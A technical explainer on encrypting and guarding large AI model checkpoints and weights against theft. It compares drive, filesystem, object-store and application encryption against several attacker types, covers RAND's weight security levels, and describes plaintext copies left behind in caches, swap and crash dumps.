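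A team can reduce the work by letting only one export service decrypt checkpoints. The service reads a full checkpoint and passes on only what each tool needs, such as the 2 TB of bf16 weights without the optimizer state. The team then has one program to modify and one place to log access, but anyone who controls the service can read every checkpoint.

Another objection is that the keys and the plaintext are both in the memory of the training process, where root on the host and any library the program loads can read them. Python makes this worse because it gives the programmer little control over how many copies of a value remain in memory. A crash dump may also contain the key as well as the weights. Keeping the encryption code and keys in a small separate process protects the keys from a faulty library, but not the weights, which the training program needs as plaintext. Using a short-lived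 key for each shard limits the loss, because someone who steals one key can read only 14 GB of the 1.4 PB.

Losing a key may worry a team more than having it stolen. If the run's wrapping key is lost, all 100 checkpoints become unreadable, and a crash would then destroy months of training. As with SSE-C, the storage provider can't recover the data.

The usual precaution is to wrap each data key twice, once under the everyday wrapping key and once under a recovery key that the team keeps offline. For 100,000 shards, the second set of wrapped keys takes up about 6 MB. *SAFE* (2026), a draft proposal for an encrypted file format, supports this by letting several recipients unwrap the same file's key. It can also require two credentials together, such as a passphrase and a private key, so that someone who finds only one of them can't use the recovery copy. The draft was due to expire on September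 16, so a team should borrow the idea rather than depend on the format. Before a long run, someone should restore a checkpoint using only the recovery key.

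## Which attacker each layer stops

FedRAMP, the US government program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, advises choosing where to encrypt based on the likely attacker. The advice accompanies its security control SC-28(1), and ATO Pathways' *SC-28.1* reproduces it with three examples. Full-disk encryption may suit a mobile device, because the main threat is losing it while its storage is locked. For a database with one customer, an intruder in the operating system is more likely, so filesystem encryption would often protect better. For a database with many customers, a separate key for each customer's records may be more appropriate.

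A training cluster can face all three threats at once, because it discards drives, intruders may get into its hosts, and several runs may share one store. The table below applies FedRAMP's reasoning to the seven attackers. It assumes that the team has set up each layer well, so drives lock when they lose power, machines fetch their keys from a separate key server, and the training program encrypts everything it writes. It also assumes that each attacker wants to read the weights of the current run.

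| Attacker | Drive | Block | Filesystem | Object store | Application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive thief | Stops if the firmware is sound | Stops | Stops | Stops if the drive came from the store | Stops |
| Intruder at a running machine | Does not stop | Stops if memory yields no key or plaintext | Stops if memory yields no key or plaintext | Stops if memory yields no key or plaintext | Stops if memory yields no key or plaintext |
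| Storage operator | Does not stop | Stops if it runs on the training host | Stops if it runs on the training host | Does not stop | Stops if the operator cannot use the keys |
| Holder of stolen storage credentials | Does not stop | Stops if it runs on the training host | Stops if it runs on the training host | Stops if the credential cannot use the wrapping key | Stops if the credential cannot unwrap data keys |
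| Other user on the same host | Does not stop | Does not stop | Stops if the key is not loaded | Stops if the user cannot get the job's credentials | Stops if the user cannot get the job's credentials |
| Root on a training host | Does not stop | Does not stop | Does not stop | Does not stop | Stops if the host can only wrap keys, and then only for stored checkpoints |
| Authorized insider | Does not stop | Does not stop | Does not stop | Does not stop | Does not stop |

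### The contested cells

The top row lists a condition for drive encryption because of the flaws the Radboud researchers found, and one for the object store because it encrypts only its own drives. If a training host writes a fast first copy of its shard to a local drive, that copy is plaintext unless another layer encrypts it.

An intruder with physical access to a running server can use the hot-plug attack to read plaintext from an unlocked self-encrypting drive. If dm-crypt encrypts the drive, the same attack yields only ciphertext, because the volume key stays in the server's memory. The intruder would then have to get the key from the memory chips, which keep their contents briefly after losing power, and longer when cold. Someone with the right tools can chill the chips, move them to another machine and search for keys. A storage server's memory doesn't contain the keys if the training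 hosts encrypt the data, as Lustre's clients do.

FedRAMP's second example holds for only some intruders. Once a host has loaded an fscrypt key, an intruder with root can open every file encrypted under it. The advantage over full-disk encryption is that the host can unlock only part of a drive. If a local drive has checkpoints from five projects and the current job uses one, root can read all five under dm-crypt, but only one under fscrypt if the host has loaded only that project's key. This protects the other four projects, but the gain is smaller than the guidance suggests because the running project is still exposed.

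SC-28 also covers only information at rest. NIST defines this as information that is neither in process nor in transit, in text reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-28 Protection of Information at Rest*. A cluster can therefore comply with the control while every host has plaintext weights in memory.

Application encryption stops the storage operator only if the operator can't use the keys. This is harder to judge when one company runs both the storage and the key management service. A rogue storage administrator has only ciphertext and would need help from someone who controls the key service. But the company as a whole holds both the ciphertext and the wrapping key, so a court order or a deep intrusion could expose both. A team can reasonably use the same provider for both services unless it worries about the company itself, in which case it needs to keep the wrapping key elsewhere.

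### Theft of a drive from a failed server

Suppose a storage server fails and a 61 TB drive, one of the 23 that hold the archive, disappears during the repair. The thief connects the unpowered drive to a laptop.

If nobody turned on locking and no other layer encrypts the data, the thief can read 61 TB of plaintext. If the store spreads each of the 100 checkpoints evenly over all 23 drives, the stolen drive holds about 4 percent of every checkpoint, including 87 GB of the latest 2 TB of weights. If the store also chose the location of each piece at random, the chance that a given part of the model is missing from the drive in all 100 checkpoints is (22/23)¹⁰⁰, or 1.2 percent, so the thief would have some version of almost 99 percent of the weights.

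A patchwork of weights from different training steps differs from the finished model, but some further training might repair the mismatches if the checkpoints all come from late in the same run, because late checkpoints are similar. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would probably fail if the 100 checkpoints spanned the whole run. Still, a team shouldn't rely on spreading data across drives instead of encrypting it.

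With locking on, the drive rejects read commands from the thief's laptop. The flash chips contain only ciphertext, so even after removing them, the thief would need a firmware flaw like the one in the Crucial MX100 to read the data.

A thief who steals a drive encrypted with dm-crypt can read every sector, but gets ciphertext and a LUKS header that contains encrypted copies of the volume key. Guessing the secret that decrypts those copies is infeasible if it is 32 random bytes from a key server, but may be feasible if an administrator chose a short password.

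Under object-store or application encryption, someone who steals a drive gets ciphertext and perhaps some wrapped data keys. Only the key service can unwrap those keys, and having the drive doesn't authorize the thief to use that service.

### Theft with a storage credential used from outside

Suppose a developer copied a training host's storage credential to a laptop for debugging. A thief finds the credential and uses it from a rented server in another country. At this point the thief has the credential but no weights.

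The thief first lists the bucket. As with fscrypt, the sizes of the shards reveal the size of the model, and the names show the latest training step. None of the five kinds of encryption hides this, because the store has to record the names and sizes of its objects. The training program could use meaningless names and add padding, but few teams would bother.

Next, the thief requests the weights. With plain Safetensors-style files, the headers show where the weights are, so the thief can skip the optimizer state and fetch 2 GB from each shard. Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, all 2 TB arrive in about 27 minutes. Drive encryption and dm-crypt on the storage servers don't stop this, because the servers decrypt the data before sending it. The team's own wrapping key doesn't help either, because a training host's credential usually includes permission to use it.

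A bucket rule that accepts requests only from the cluster's own network would stop this thief before encryption mattered. Revoking the hosts' permission to read the bucket between restarts would too. Both are access controls that work with any encryption layer.

If the training program encrypted the shards and their indexes, the thief can't pick out the weights and has to download all 14 TB, which takes about three hours. The thief then has ciphertext and 1,000 wrapped data keys. On a single cloud platform, it's convenient to let one role both read the bucket and unwrap keys. If the team did that, the stolen credential can also unwrap the keys, and application encryption delays the thief by only one extra request per shard. The team can prevent this by requiring a separate credential for the key service, or by having the service accept requests only from approved software inside the cluster.

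A thief who has copied the ciphertext and wrapped keys still has them after the key service refuses to unwrap the keys, and even after the credential is revoked. If the wrapping key leaks later, the thief can then read the weights. When S3 denies the request for the object, the thief gets no data, so a team that encrypts in the application still needs strict permissions on the bucket.

### Theft by root on a training host

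An attacker who gains root on one of the 1,000 hosts can immediately read whatever is in that machine's memory. With an even split, this includes 2 GB of bf16 weights, a thousandth of the model. But in fully sharded training, each host also temporarily collects each layer's full weights from the other hosts for every batch, so the attacker could copy all 2 TB as they pass through, without touching storage. In pipeline training, where each group of hosts handles only certain layers, the attacker sees only the layers handled by that host's group.

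Storage is the other route to the full model. The attacker can read only the data there that the host's keys and permissions give access to.

| Where encryption happens | What root on one host can read from storage |
| --- | --- |
| Drive or dm-crypt on the host | Everything on the host's own unlocked drives |
| fscrypt on a shared directory | All 100 checkpoints, using the master key in the kernel |
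| Object store, with a role that can read the bucket | All 100 checkpoints, using the host's credential |
| Application, when the host can only wrap keys | Nothing beyond the shard it is saving |
| Application, when the host can unwrap its own shards | 14 GB from each checkpoint, if the shards keep the same hosts |

The fourth row is the best result, but it lasts only until the next restart, when hosts need to unwrap keys. At the failure rate of the Llama 3 cluster, a restart comes about every three hours, and an attacker can wait for one or crash the job to cause one. The attacker can then collect the whole checkpoint if the key service lets every host unwrap every shard, but only one or two shards if each host gets only the keys for the shards it has to load. Restricting keys this way takes some work, because the key service has to get the shard assignments from the job scheduler.

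No storage layer can protect weights from an attacker who uses root access to read them from memory. The only remedy is to decrypt them somewhere that root can't read. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for labs that expect attacks by the most capable states. In its design, the accelerator receives encrypted data, decrypts them internally, and encrypts the results before the host can access them. A secure element inside the accelerator stores the keys. The Graphcore prototype worked similarly.

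Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips fall short of this. The memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators relies on a protected area in the host's processor, and the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Root might also combine individually authorized operations into a sequence that exports the weights. The weights must still be plaintext inside the chip during computation, so their draft requires protection against physical tampering there.

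### When a second layer helps

The US National Security Agency (NSA) runs Commercial Solutions for Classified, a program that lets government agencies protect classified data with combinations of commercial products. NSA's *Capability Packages* describes the approved combinations. For connections between sites, NSA requires two nested, independent encryption tunnels. Its package for data at rest, updated to version 5.1.0 in March 2026, adds a design with two layers of software full-disk encryption.

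Any commercial encryption product may have an undiscovered flaw, but breaking two layers from different products requires a flaw in each, which is much harder to achieve. When Radboud researchers bypassed the Crucial MX100's built-in encryption, data that a team had also encrypted with dm-crypt would have remained unreadable.

How much the second layer adds depends on what the layers share. Suppose an attacker has a chance p₁ of breaking one layer and p₂ of breaking the other, and a chance s of finding something that opens both. If these are otherwise independent, the chance of reading the data is:

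P = s + (1 − s) · p₁ · p₂

If p₁ and p₂ are both 5 percent and the layers share no weakness, P is 0.25 percent, twenty times better than one layer. If both layers get their keys from a server that the attacker has a 2 percent chance of breaking into, P rises to about 2.2 percent, only about twice as good as one layer. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a shared weakness soon matters more than the strength of either layer.

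Encryption layers can easily end up sharing a key server by accident. If one server unlocks the drives and also supplies the dm-crypt secrets, an intruder there gets the keys to both layers, even if those keys have different names.

Code is harder to check. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two network encryptors in series between facilities, from different manufacturers, and cite the NSA's "Rule of Two". But both manufacturers may use the same open-source library, so one flaw could affect both products. OpenSSL, which secures much of the internet's traffic, had 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years, according to a study of how to protect model weights from theft by the US research organization RAND (2024). A buyer should therefore ask which cryptographic library each product uses, as well as who made it.

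Administrators are probably the most neglected of the three. If the same person can change the settings of both layers, or one deployment script installs both keys, a single stolen login defeats both layers. Large organizations can give the layers to different teams. A small lab may have only two or three people who understand the storage system, in which case there is little real separation between the layers.

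The table applies these tests to some likely pairs.

| Pair of layers | Separate keys? | Separate code? | Separate administrators? | Who has to break both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dm-crypt twice on one host | Only with two key servers | No | No, root controls both | Drive thief |
| Self-encrypting drive and dm-crypt | Only with two key servers | Yes | Usually no | Drive thief |
| AWS's two-layer encryption | Yes | The customer can't check | No, AWS runs both | Drive thief |
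| Self-encrypting drive and application | Yes, in most setups | Yes | Often | Drive thief |
| Object store with the team's key, and application | Only with separate wrapping keys | Yes | Only if the team arranges it | Drive thief, holder of stolen credentials |

The last column shows the main weakness of the argument for two layers. A team that counts layers without checking which attackers have to break them will overestimate its protection. A drive thief has to break both layers in every pair, but a single good layer already stops that attacker. Only the last two pairs have a layer that works against the storage operator, and each has just one. An attacker with root on a training host faces at most the application layer, and only for stored checkpoints.

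The NSA's design makes more sense for equipment that people carry and may lose, which seems to be its main target. The latest data-at-rest package suggests this because it expands the options for restricting access by location and the cases that call for multi-factor authentication. The risk assessment for each package is classified, so the public can't see how valuable the agency considers the second layer.

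A second layer also makes data loss more likely, because losing either key makes the checkpoints unreadable. If the team has a 1 percent chance of losing each key in a given year, adding the second layer raises the yearly chance of losing the archive from 1 percent to almost 2 percent.

For a training cluster, the best combination is probably application encryption on top of locked self-encrypting drives. The drives add little work and encrypt whatever the training program doesn't, such as logs, crash dumps and plaintext in local caches. This coverage is a better reason to use them than the small chance that someone breaks the application's AES-GCM encryption.

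### Who can read the weights, and how much can leave

Some security experts would spend less effort on choosing a layer and more on limiting how many people and programs can reach plaintext and how fast data can leave the data center. Two of the three thefts above, those using the stolen credential and the root account, give this view some support. Both worked because something with permission to read the weights passed them to the attacker.

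RAND's study also shows how little of a strong defense depends on the cipher. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 is meant to withstand organized criminals and insiders, SL4 most routine operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. These are the measures closest to weight storage:

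| Level | Encryption and keys | Access and outgoing data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | 128-bit encryption on a best-effort basis | |
| SL2 | 256-bit encryption with managed keys | Control over copies of the weights |
| SL3 | | Few storage sites, and no direct read access even for authorized users |
| SL4 | Confidential computing, where available | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on output rate |
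| SL5 | No way to recover a lost key | A completely isolated storage network, and supervised physical access for everyone |

Only SL2 introduces longer keys. Most of the new storage measures at higher levels limit who can reach the weights and how the weights can leave. The SL3 rule is the only measure discussed so far that does much to stop authorized insiders. Encryption doesn't stop someone who is authorized to read the weights, but a researcher who can only send requests to the model through a restricted interface has no file to copy.

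Encryption still has a place at the higher levels. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that the next strategic step was confidential computing, which keeps a running program's memory encrypted and out of the administrator's reach. Like application encryption, it moves decryption further from storage. SL5 bans key recovery, whereas an ordinary team should keep an offline recovery key. RAND accepts the risk of losing a key at SL5 because anyone who steals a recovery key can read everything it opens. A team below SL5 is more likely to lose a key than to have a foreign intelligence service steal it from a safe.

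The experts disagreed about the access measures as well. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on output rate, which supporters considered extremely useful and of little harm to legitimate work, while critics considered them ineffective and severely disruptive. RAND did not settle either dispute, but it suggests that the number of authorized people would matter less if interfaces were restricted.

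More recent guidance also treats encryption as one measure among many. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) expands that level into 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack that its researchers consider highly feasible. They adapted the controls from NIST's general catalog and estimate that an organization could introduce them in six to 12 months. Another RAND guide puts encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorized personnel in a single control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strong integrity and access controls. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, includes storage systems in its comparison of AI data centers with traditional supercomputing centers.

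### A physical limit on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues take the idea of limiting output furthest. Their draft, version 0.1, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It puts every system that directly handles the weights in a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network inside one building. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how many bytes can leave per second. Even an attacker who had defeated every other control without anyone noticing could send the weights out no faster than that limit.

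Under the draft, organizations should set their own limit based on the model's size and their threat model. At 63 kB/s, stealing the example's 2 TB of weights would take a year. An ordinary 10 Gbit/s connection is about 20,000 times faster. Yet 63 kB/s is enough for about 10,000 English words per second, which may cover the text that researchers need from the model.

That calculation overestimates how long the theft would take, because a thief can compress the weights first. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 makes the model somewhat worse but leaves only 500 GB to send, which would take three months at the same rate. The limit should therefore be based on the smallest copy worth stealing. The thief also has to share the connection with legitimate traffic or displace it, and a sudden drop in normal output might alert someone. The approach works only if the model is much larger than its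 useful output, and the draft requires other controls where it is not.

At 63 kB/s, a 14 TB checkpoint would take seven years to leave the enclave, so the team couldn't use an outside object store. The checkpoints, the storage servers and their administrators would all have to be inside. Thiergart and colleagues also forbid direct network connections between enclaves, and admit that this rule may make training across several sites infeasible.

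A finished model that only answers requests is easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for such models, with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but now argues that operators can build such centers with proven technology. The proposal depends on fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, and a training team that changes its code every day could hardly work under those conditions.

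A network transfer limit doesn't apply to data that someone carries out on a drive. One 61 TB drive can hold 30 copies of the weights and fits in a coat pocket. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers between enclaves travel on physical media and must be encrypted. Someone who steals such a drive in transit is the simplest attacker in the table, and any well-configured encryption layer that covers the drive will keep the thief from reading it, provided the key travels separately.

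## Decrypted copies in page caches and node-local caches

Application encryption keeps plaintext weights off the storage servers, but each host must still decrypt its shard before training. The host's drives need not contain readable weights if the training program decrypts straight into memory. But if a loader or caching tool writes the decrypted data to a file on the host's drive, the checkpoint's encryption no longer protects the weights from someone who steals that drive.

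While training runs, an attacker with root can read the live weights anyway, so a second decrypted copy in the same memory adds little risk. A copy is more dangerous if it outlasts the job, if an ordinary user can open it, or if it reaches a drive that someone can carry away.

### Copies left by one restart

Suppose the job restarts after a crash, and a host reads its 14 GB shard through a mount, a program that makes a bucket look like a local directory. The mount downloads the shard and may save a copy in a node-local cache on the host's own drive to speed up later reads. The kernel puts the file's contents in the page cache. The training program reads the file or maps it into its own memory, decrypts it if necessary, and moves the result through a page-locked staging buffer to the accelerators. Within ten minutes, the next asynchronous save copies the updated weights back into host memory.

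Any of the following copies may contain plaintext, depending on where decryption happens.

| Copy | How long it lasts | Who can read it | What removes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page cache | Until the kernel needs the memory, often long after the job | Root, and users with permission to open the file | Deleting the file, unmounting, or dropping the cache |
| Memory-mapped weight file | The file lasts until someone deletes it, and its cached pages as above | Root, users with permission to open the file, and a drive thief | Erasing the file's data from the drive and dropping the cache |
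| Shared-memory staging | Until a program deletes it or the host reboots, even if the job crashes | Root, and users with permission to open it | Deleting it, or rebooting |
| Asynchronous checkpoint buffer | Until the next save overwrites it or the process ends | Root and the training process | Overwriting it, or ending the process |
| Node-local cache file | From minutes to months, depending on the tool | Root, users with access to the directory, and a drive thief | Erasing the file's data from the drive |
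| Swap | Until the kernel reuses the space, even across reboots | Root and a drive thief | Overwriting it, or destroying its key |
| Crash dump | Until someone or a clean-up rule deletes it | Root, the dump's readers, and a drive thief | Erasing its data everywhere the dump was sent |

An intruder who can extract a running server's memory can read every decrypted copy held there. On a flash drive, a deleted file's data also remains until the drive's next internal clean-up.

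The encryption layer determines what the host's file cache contains:

| Where encryption happens | File cache on the training host | Memory of the storage server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-encrypting drive | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| dm-crypt or fscrypt on the host's local drive | Plaintext | No server involved |
| Lustre or Storage Scale client | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
| Object store, read through a mount | Plaintext | Plaintext |
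| Training application | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

Application encryption is the only option that keeps the data encrypted in the host's cache. Another user who can open the file sees only ciphertext, and pages left in the cache after the job ends don't expose the data.

But application encryption also makes the weights more likely to end up in swap or a crash dump. When Linux runs short of memory, it discards unmodified pages of a mapped file because it can read them again. It can't discard a buffer of decrypted weights, so it may write the buffer to swap, the drive space used for overflow from memory, unless the buffer is page-locked. By default, Linux also includes such buffers in the dump of a crashed program but leaves out mapped files. Weights that a program decrypts into its own memory can therefore end up in both swap and crash dumps, while weights mapped from a plaintext file in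 an fscrypt directory usually stay out of both.

Crash dumps are easy to overlook because they often leave the host. Many companies send them to a central server for engineers to study, including some who have no permission to read the checkpoint bucket. A full kernel dump is worse because it can contain every program's memory and the encryption keys. Administrators often configure the dump tool to skip program memory and the page cache, but someone investigating a difficult crash may turn this filtering off.

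Buffers for asynchronous checkpoints are less of a problem, because root can get little from them that it couldn't already get from the live training process. At the write speeds VAST Data reported, each host in the example would have 14 GB waiting to be written between an eighth and half of the time. Many programs also keep the buffer for the next save, because allocating page-locked memory is slow, so the old snapshot stays in memory until new weights overwrite it.

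Shared memory needs more care because files there survive a crash of the training program. Some checkpointing tools use this to keep snapshots, usually in /dev/shm, that a restarted program can reload quickly. If the scheduler then gives the host to another team, the snapshot is still there, and only file permissions protect it. The scheduler should delete these files before it assigns the next job.

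### After the key is gone

Removing an fscrypt master key doesn't necessarily remove data the host has already decrypted with it. Linux kernel documentation from before version 5.4 warns that recently read files stay accessible at least until someone unmounts the filesystem or drops the kernel's file caches. The kernel doesn't need the key to return a page that is already in memory as plaintext.

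Linux 5.4 added a command that closes most of this gap by wiping the master key and evicting the files that the kernel had unlocked with it. If a program still has a file open, that file stays readable and the command reports that some files are busy. A clean-up script should therefore stop the job's processes before it removes the key, and treat a busy report as a failure. The Linux kernel documentation recommends managing encryption through an existing tool, such as the fscrypt command-line program, because code that calls the kernel directly may introduce security bugs.

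Some plaintext can stay in memory even after an encryption key is successfully removed. Since Linux 4.12, the kernel has erased its own fscrypt keys before freeing their memory, but programs have to erase any copies they hold. The kernel doesn't normally erase decrypted file contents when it frees the pages that hold them. Another user's program can't read those contents, because the kernel clears a page before giving it to a new process, but root or an intruder with a copy of the memory might. Starting Linux with the option init_on_free=1 makes the kernel clear memory when freeing it, which slows the host somewhat.

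With direct I/O (the O_DIRECT flag), a program reading from a dm-crypt volume gets the decrypted data in its own buffer. The kernel keeps no cached copy, so every later reader has to go back to the drive. Programs that map weight files into memory can't use direct I/O, because mapping uses the file's page-cache pages.

When a request doesn't qualify for direct I/O, fscrypt silently falls back to the page cache, so a team may think it has avoided the plaintext copy when it hasn't. The team can check in a few seconds with the Linux tool fincore, which shows how much of a file is in the page cache. Direct I/O adds no secrecy for files that the training program has encrypted, though it may save memory.

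### Disk caches of object-store clients

A node-local cache stores the bytes that pass through it. If the training program encrypted the shard before uploading it, the cache contains ciphertext with any client. If only the object store encrypted the shard, the client receives plaintext and can write the plaintext to the node's drive.

| Client | Documentation | Is cached data encrypted? | Whose key? | When the client deletes it |
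| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountpoint for Amazon S3, local cache | June 2026 | No | None | On mounting and unmounting |
| Cloud Storage FUSE | Version 3, May and June 2026 | No, in practice | None that restricts local readers | When it needs space; files can remain after unmounting |
| JuiceFS | Version 1.4, August 2026 | No, even with JuiceFS encryption on | None | When it needs space |
| Alluxio Enterprise Data Analytics | Version 2.10 | Yes, in directories the administrator selects | The operator's, in HashiCorp Vault | When it needs space, or on command |
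| Alluxio Enterprise AI | Version 3.8, latest release September 2026 | Not among the listed security features | None listed | When it needs space, at expiry, or on command |

Mountpoint is AWS's program for mounting S3 buckets. AWS's *Configuring and using Mountpoint* warns that the optional local cache contains unencrypted object contents and advises restricting access to its directory. A team's own wrapping key in KMS doesn't protect this copy, because someone who can open the directory can read it without KMS permission and without leaving an entry in CloudTrail.

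Mountpoint has the clearest deletion rule of these clients. It empties the cache when it unmounts a bucket and again at the next mount, which also removes files left by a crash. But a host that fails and is sent out for repair may never mount a bucket again, so its drive can leave the building with the cache still on it.

AWS also offers a shared cache, in a separate bucket, for objects of up to 1 MB. The example's shards are too large for it, but configuration files might end up there. Anyone with access to that bucket can read the copies, even without permission to read the originals. Mountpoint never deletes the copies, so a team that uses this cache should set an expiry rule.

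Google's documents contradict each other about Cloud Storage FUSE, the equivalent program for its object store. Google Cloud says the cached files are in an encrypted format. Cloud Storage FUSE's *Read/Writes*, from the software's own project, uses nearly the same sentence but calls the format unencrypted. Both warn that any user or process with access to the cache directory can read the files. Google Cloud may mean the encryption it applies to all its disks, which doesn't restrict a program running on the host. A team should treat this cache as plaintext.

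The file cache is also likely to hold weights. Google Cloud recommends it for restoring checkpoints, because parallel downloads use the cache directory and can load a model up to nine times faster. If a program reads from the beginning of a file, Cloud Storage FUSE downloads the whole file, even if the program needs only a small part. A script that checks the short header of every shard could therefore leave 14 TB of weights and optimizer state on the machine that runs it, if the drive has room. The files may remain after unmounting or a restart, so Google Cloud recommends deleting them by hand. An administrator can exclude files from the cache by name, but this makes restores slower.

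Saving can leave plaintext on the drive too. Since version 3.0, Cloud Storage FUSE has uploaded new files directly as the program writes them. But it first builds a temporary copy on the local drive if the program writes out of order, changes an existing file or, on a small machine, opens more than four files for writing at once. It normally deletes this copy after the upload.

JuiceFS, a filesystem that keeps its data in an object store, can encrypt data on the host before uploading it, so the object store receives only ciphertext. But JuiceFS's *Data Encryption* warns that the local cache remains unencrypted and suggests putting it on an encrypted filesystem or volume. An administrator who turns on encryption and sees ciphertext in the bucket could easily assume that the cached copies on the hosts' drives are encrypted too.

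JuiceFS's *Cache* lists a default cache size of 100 GiB per host, enough for seven of the example's shards. With a restart about every three hours, a host that loaded a new shard each time would have almost a day's worth of shards in its cache. When the cache reaches its limit, JuiceFS removes older and less-used blocks first. A single read can also leave plaintext in the page cache and in the client's memory, which JuiceFS checks before the drive.

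Alluxio makes a cache that spreads data over many machines, called workers. For its analytics product, Alluxio's *Security* describes encryption on the workers' drives, by default with AES-GCM. The administrator chooses which directories to encrypt and keeps the keys in HashiCorp Vault, a separate key server. Someone who takes a drive from a worker then gets only ciphertext from those directories, but the worker still decrypts data for any program with permission to read it. Alluxio reports that encryption made database queries take about 20 percent longer, but this is weak evidence of how much it would slow checkpoint loading.

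A training team would more likely buy Enterprise AI. Alluxio's *Security* page for that product covers encrypted connections, authentication and authorization, but not encryption of cached data. Alluxio's *Release Notes* list version 3.8-15.1.22, dated September 20, 2026, as the latest. The product may offer cache encryption that is documented elsewhere, so a buyer should ask Alluxio and, unless it confirms this, assume that the workers' drives contain whatever the object store sent.

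The workers can also keep data longer than expected. Alluxio's *Cache Eviction* explains that when machines join or leave, other workers become responsible for some of the data, but the old copies stay on the drives. Alluxio never uses these copies again, and an administrator can start a job to delete them. It would make sense to schedule that job in a cluster that loses a machine every few hours. To save space, Alluxio suggests bypassing the cache for checkpoints or giving them a short expiry, such as one hour, which also limits exposure.

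Storage Scale can also use a local drive as a read cache, but its default is more careful than JuiceFS's. According to IBM's *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device*, for version 5.0.3, Storage Scale keeps decrypted file contents in memory but doesn't copy them to the cache drive, because someone could remove that drive and read it elsewhere. They are copied there only if an administrator deliberately overrides the default.

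### A 2 TB model on 1,000 local drives

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune the finished model on the same 1,000 hosts. The training program encrypted the 2 TB of bf16 weights before uploading them, and the storage operator has never had a usable key. But the fine-tuning library reads only unencrypted weight files, so an engineer writes a start-up script that downloads the model on each host, decrypts it and saves the decrypted copy to a local drive. Each host then reads the part it needs.

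The script creates 1,000 full copies of the model, or 2 PB of plaintext, which is more than the 1.4 PB encrypted archive. If the hosts split the model evenly, each needs only about 2 GB of the weights, so almost all of the plaintext is unnecessary.

The storage operator and the holder of a stolen storage credential still get ciphertext. For attackers who can reach a host, much has changed:

- **Drive thief.** If each copy fits on one drive, a single stolen drive contains the whole model, ready to run. If one in 100 of these drives fails each year, ten complete copies leave the cluster annually for repair or disposal.
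- **Other user on the same host.** Many Linux systems let every account read newly created files by default. Unless the script sets stricter permissions, any user who can reach the directory can copy the model.
- **Root on a training host.** An attacker no longer has to collect layers as they pass through memory during training. One host has everything in a single directory, and the attacker can come back for it after the job ends.

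The files will probably also remain after the job ends, because nothing in the script deletes them, and a backup program may copy them elsewhere. Destroying the run's wrapping key would make the encrypted archive unreadable, but it would not affect the 2 PB of decrypted copies. Withdrawing a host's permission to use the key service would not affect them either.

The team would have had the same plaintext on its hosts if it had stored the model under S3's default encryption. Application encryption still protects the stored copy, but the script removed its advantage against anyone who can get a drive or an account.

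### Preventing the copies, or making them unreadable

The easiest fix for this case is to have the loader fetch and decrypt only the part of the model each host needs. The cluster then holds one copy of the model spread over 1,000 machines, and a stolen drive would contain at most 2 GB of it. This requires some work on the loading code and a file format that lets the program decrypt individual tensors or chunks, like the encrypted format in the application section.

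**Caching ciphertext.** If hosts will read the same model repeatedly, they can keep the encrypted file on the local drive and decrypt it on each read. *VFS encrypted cache*, a discussion on the forum for the cloud storage program rclone, describes one way to do this with existing tools. One mount caches the encrypted files, and a second mount on top of it decrypts them. Cached ciphertext protects the files from a local user who can open the cache directory. Disk encryption doesn't, although it does cover a stolen drive, as another user in the discussion pointed out. The decrypting mount still needs strict permissions, because anyone who can open it gets plaintext.

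This uses processor time on every read, and the host needs the data key each time. It can also take more memory than expected. Several processes can map one plaintext file and share its pages, but if eight processes each decrypt the whole 2 TB model into their own memory, the host needs 16 TB. One process should therefore decrypt each part once and pass it to the others. Root, or an intruder who extracts the memory contents, can still read the weights or use the job's key.

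When existing software needs plaintext files, the host can put them on a dm-crypt volume whose random key exists only in the kernel's memory. The volume must not have a LUKS header, which would store an encrypted copy of the key on the drive. When the job ends, the host unmounts and closes the volume, which drops the cached pages and destroys the key. This cryptographic erase also makes any deleted files still on the flash chips unreadable. If the host loses power first, the key is lost with the rest of memory.

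A host that has rebooted has to download its data again, which takes just under three minutes for 2 TB over a 100 Gbit/s connection. If all 1,000 hosts lose their volumes together, they need 2 PB, which takes 2.8 hours from a store that delivers 200 GB/s. The team can avoid most of this delay by loading only the needed parts or having hosts pass copies to one another. dm-crypt also adds work to each read and write.

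Encrypting the volume with a throwaway key protects the files if someone steals the drive, but not from root or another user with permission to open them while the volume is mounted. An intruder with access to the running machine may also find the key in memory. Closing the volume can fail if a leftover process still has a file open, so the scheduler needs to end those processes and check that the volume is closed before it assigns the host to someone else. For most teams, a volume encrypted this way is probably the best remedy for tools they can't change, because the tools see an ordinary directory.

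**Staging files only in memory**, in a filesystem such as /dev/shm, keeps them off the drives without any change to the tools. This suits a 14 GB shard but not a 2 TB model. By default, /dev/shm can use half of a host's memory, so each host would need 4 TB of memory to hold the model, or less if the administrator raises the limit and leaves enough for training. JuiceFS can keep its cache in such a directory or inside its own process, where the cache disappears when the process restarts.

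Files in /dev/shm can still go to swap, so the host has to disable swap, encrypt it or, on newer Linux versions, forbid swapping for that memory filesystem. Any of these measures keeps the files from a drive thief, but root, an intruder with access to memory, and other users with permission to open the files can still read them.

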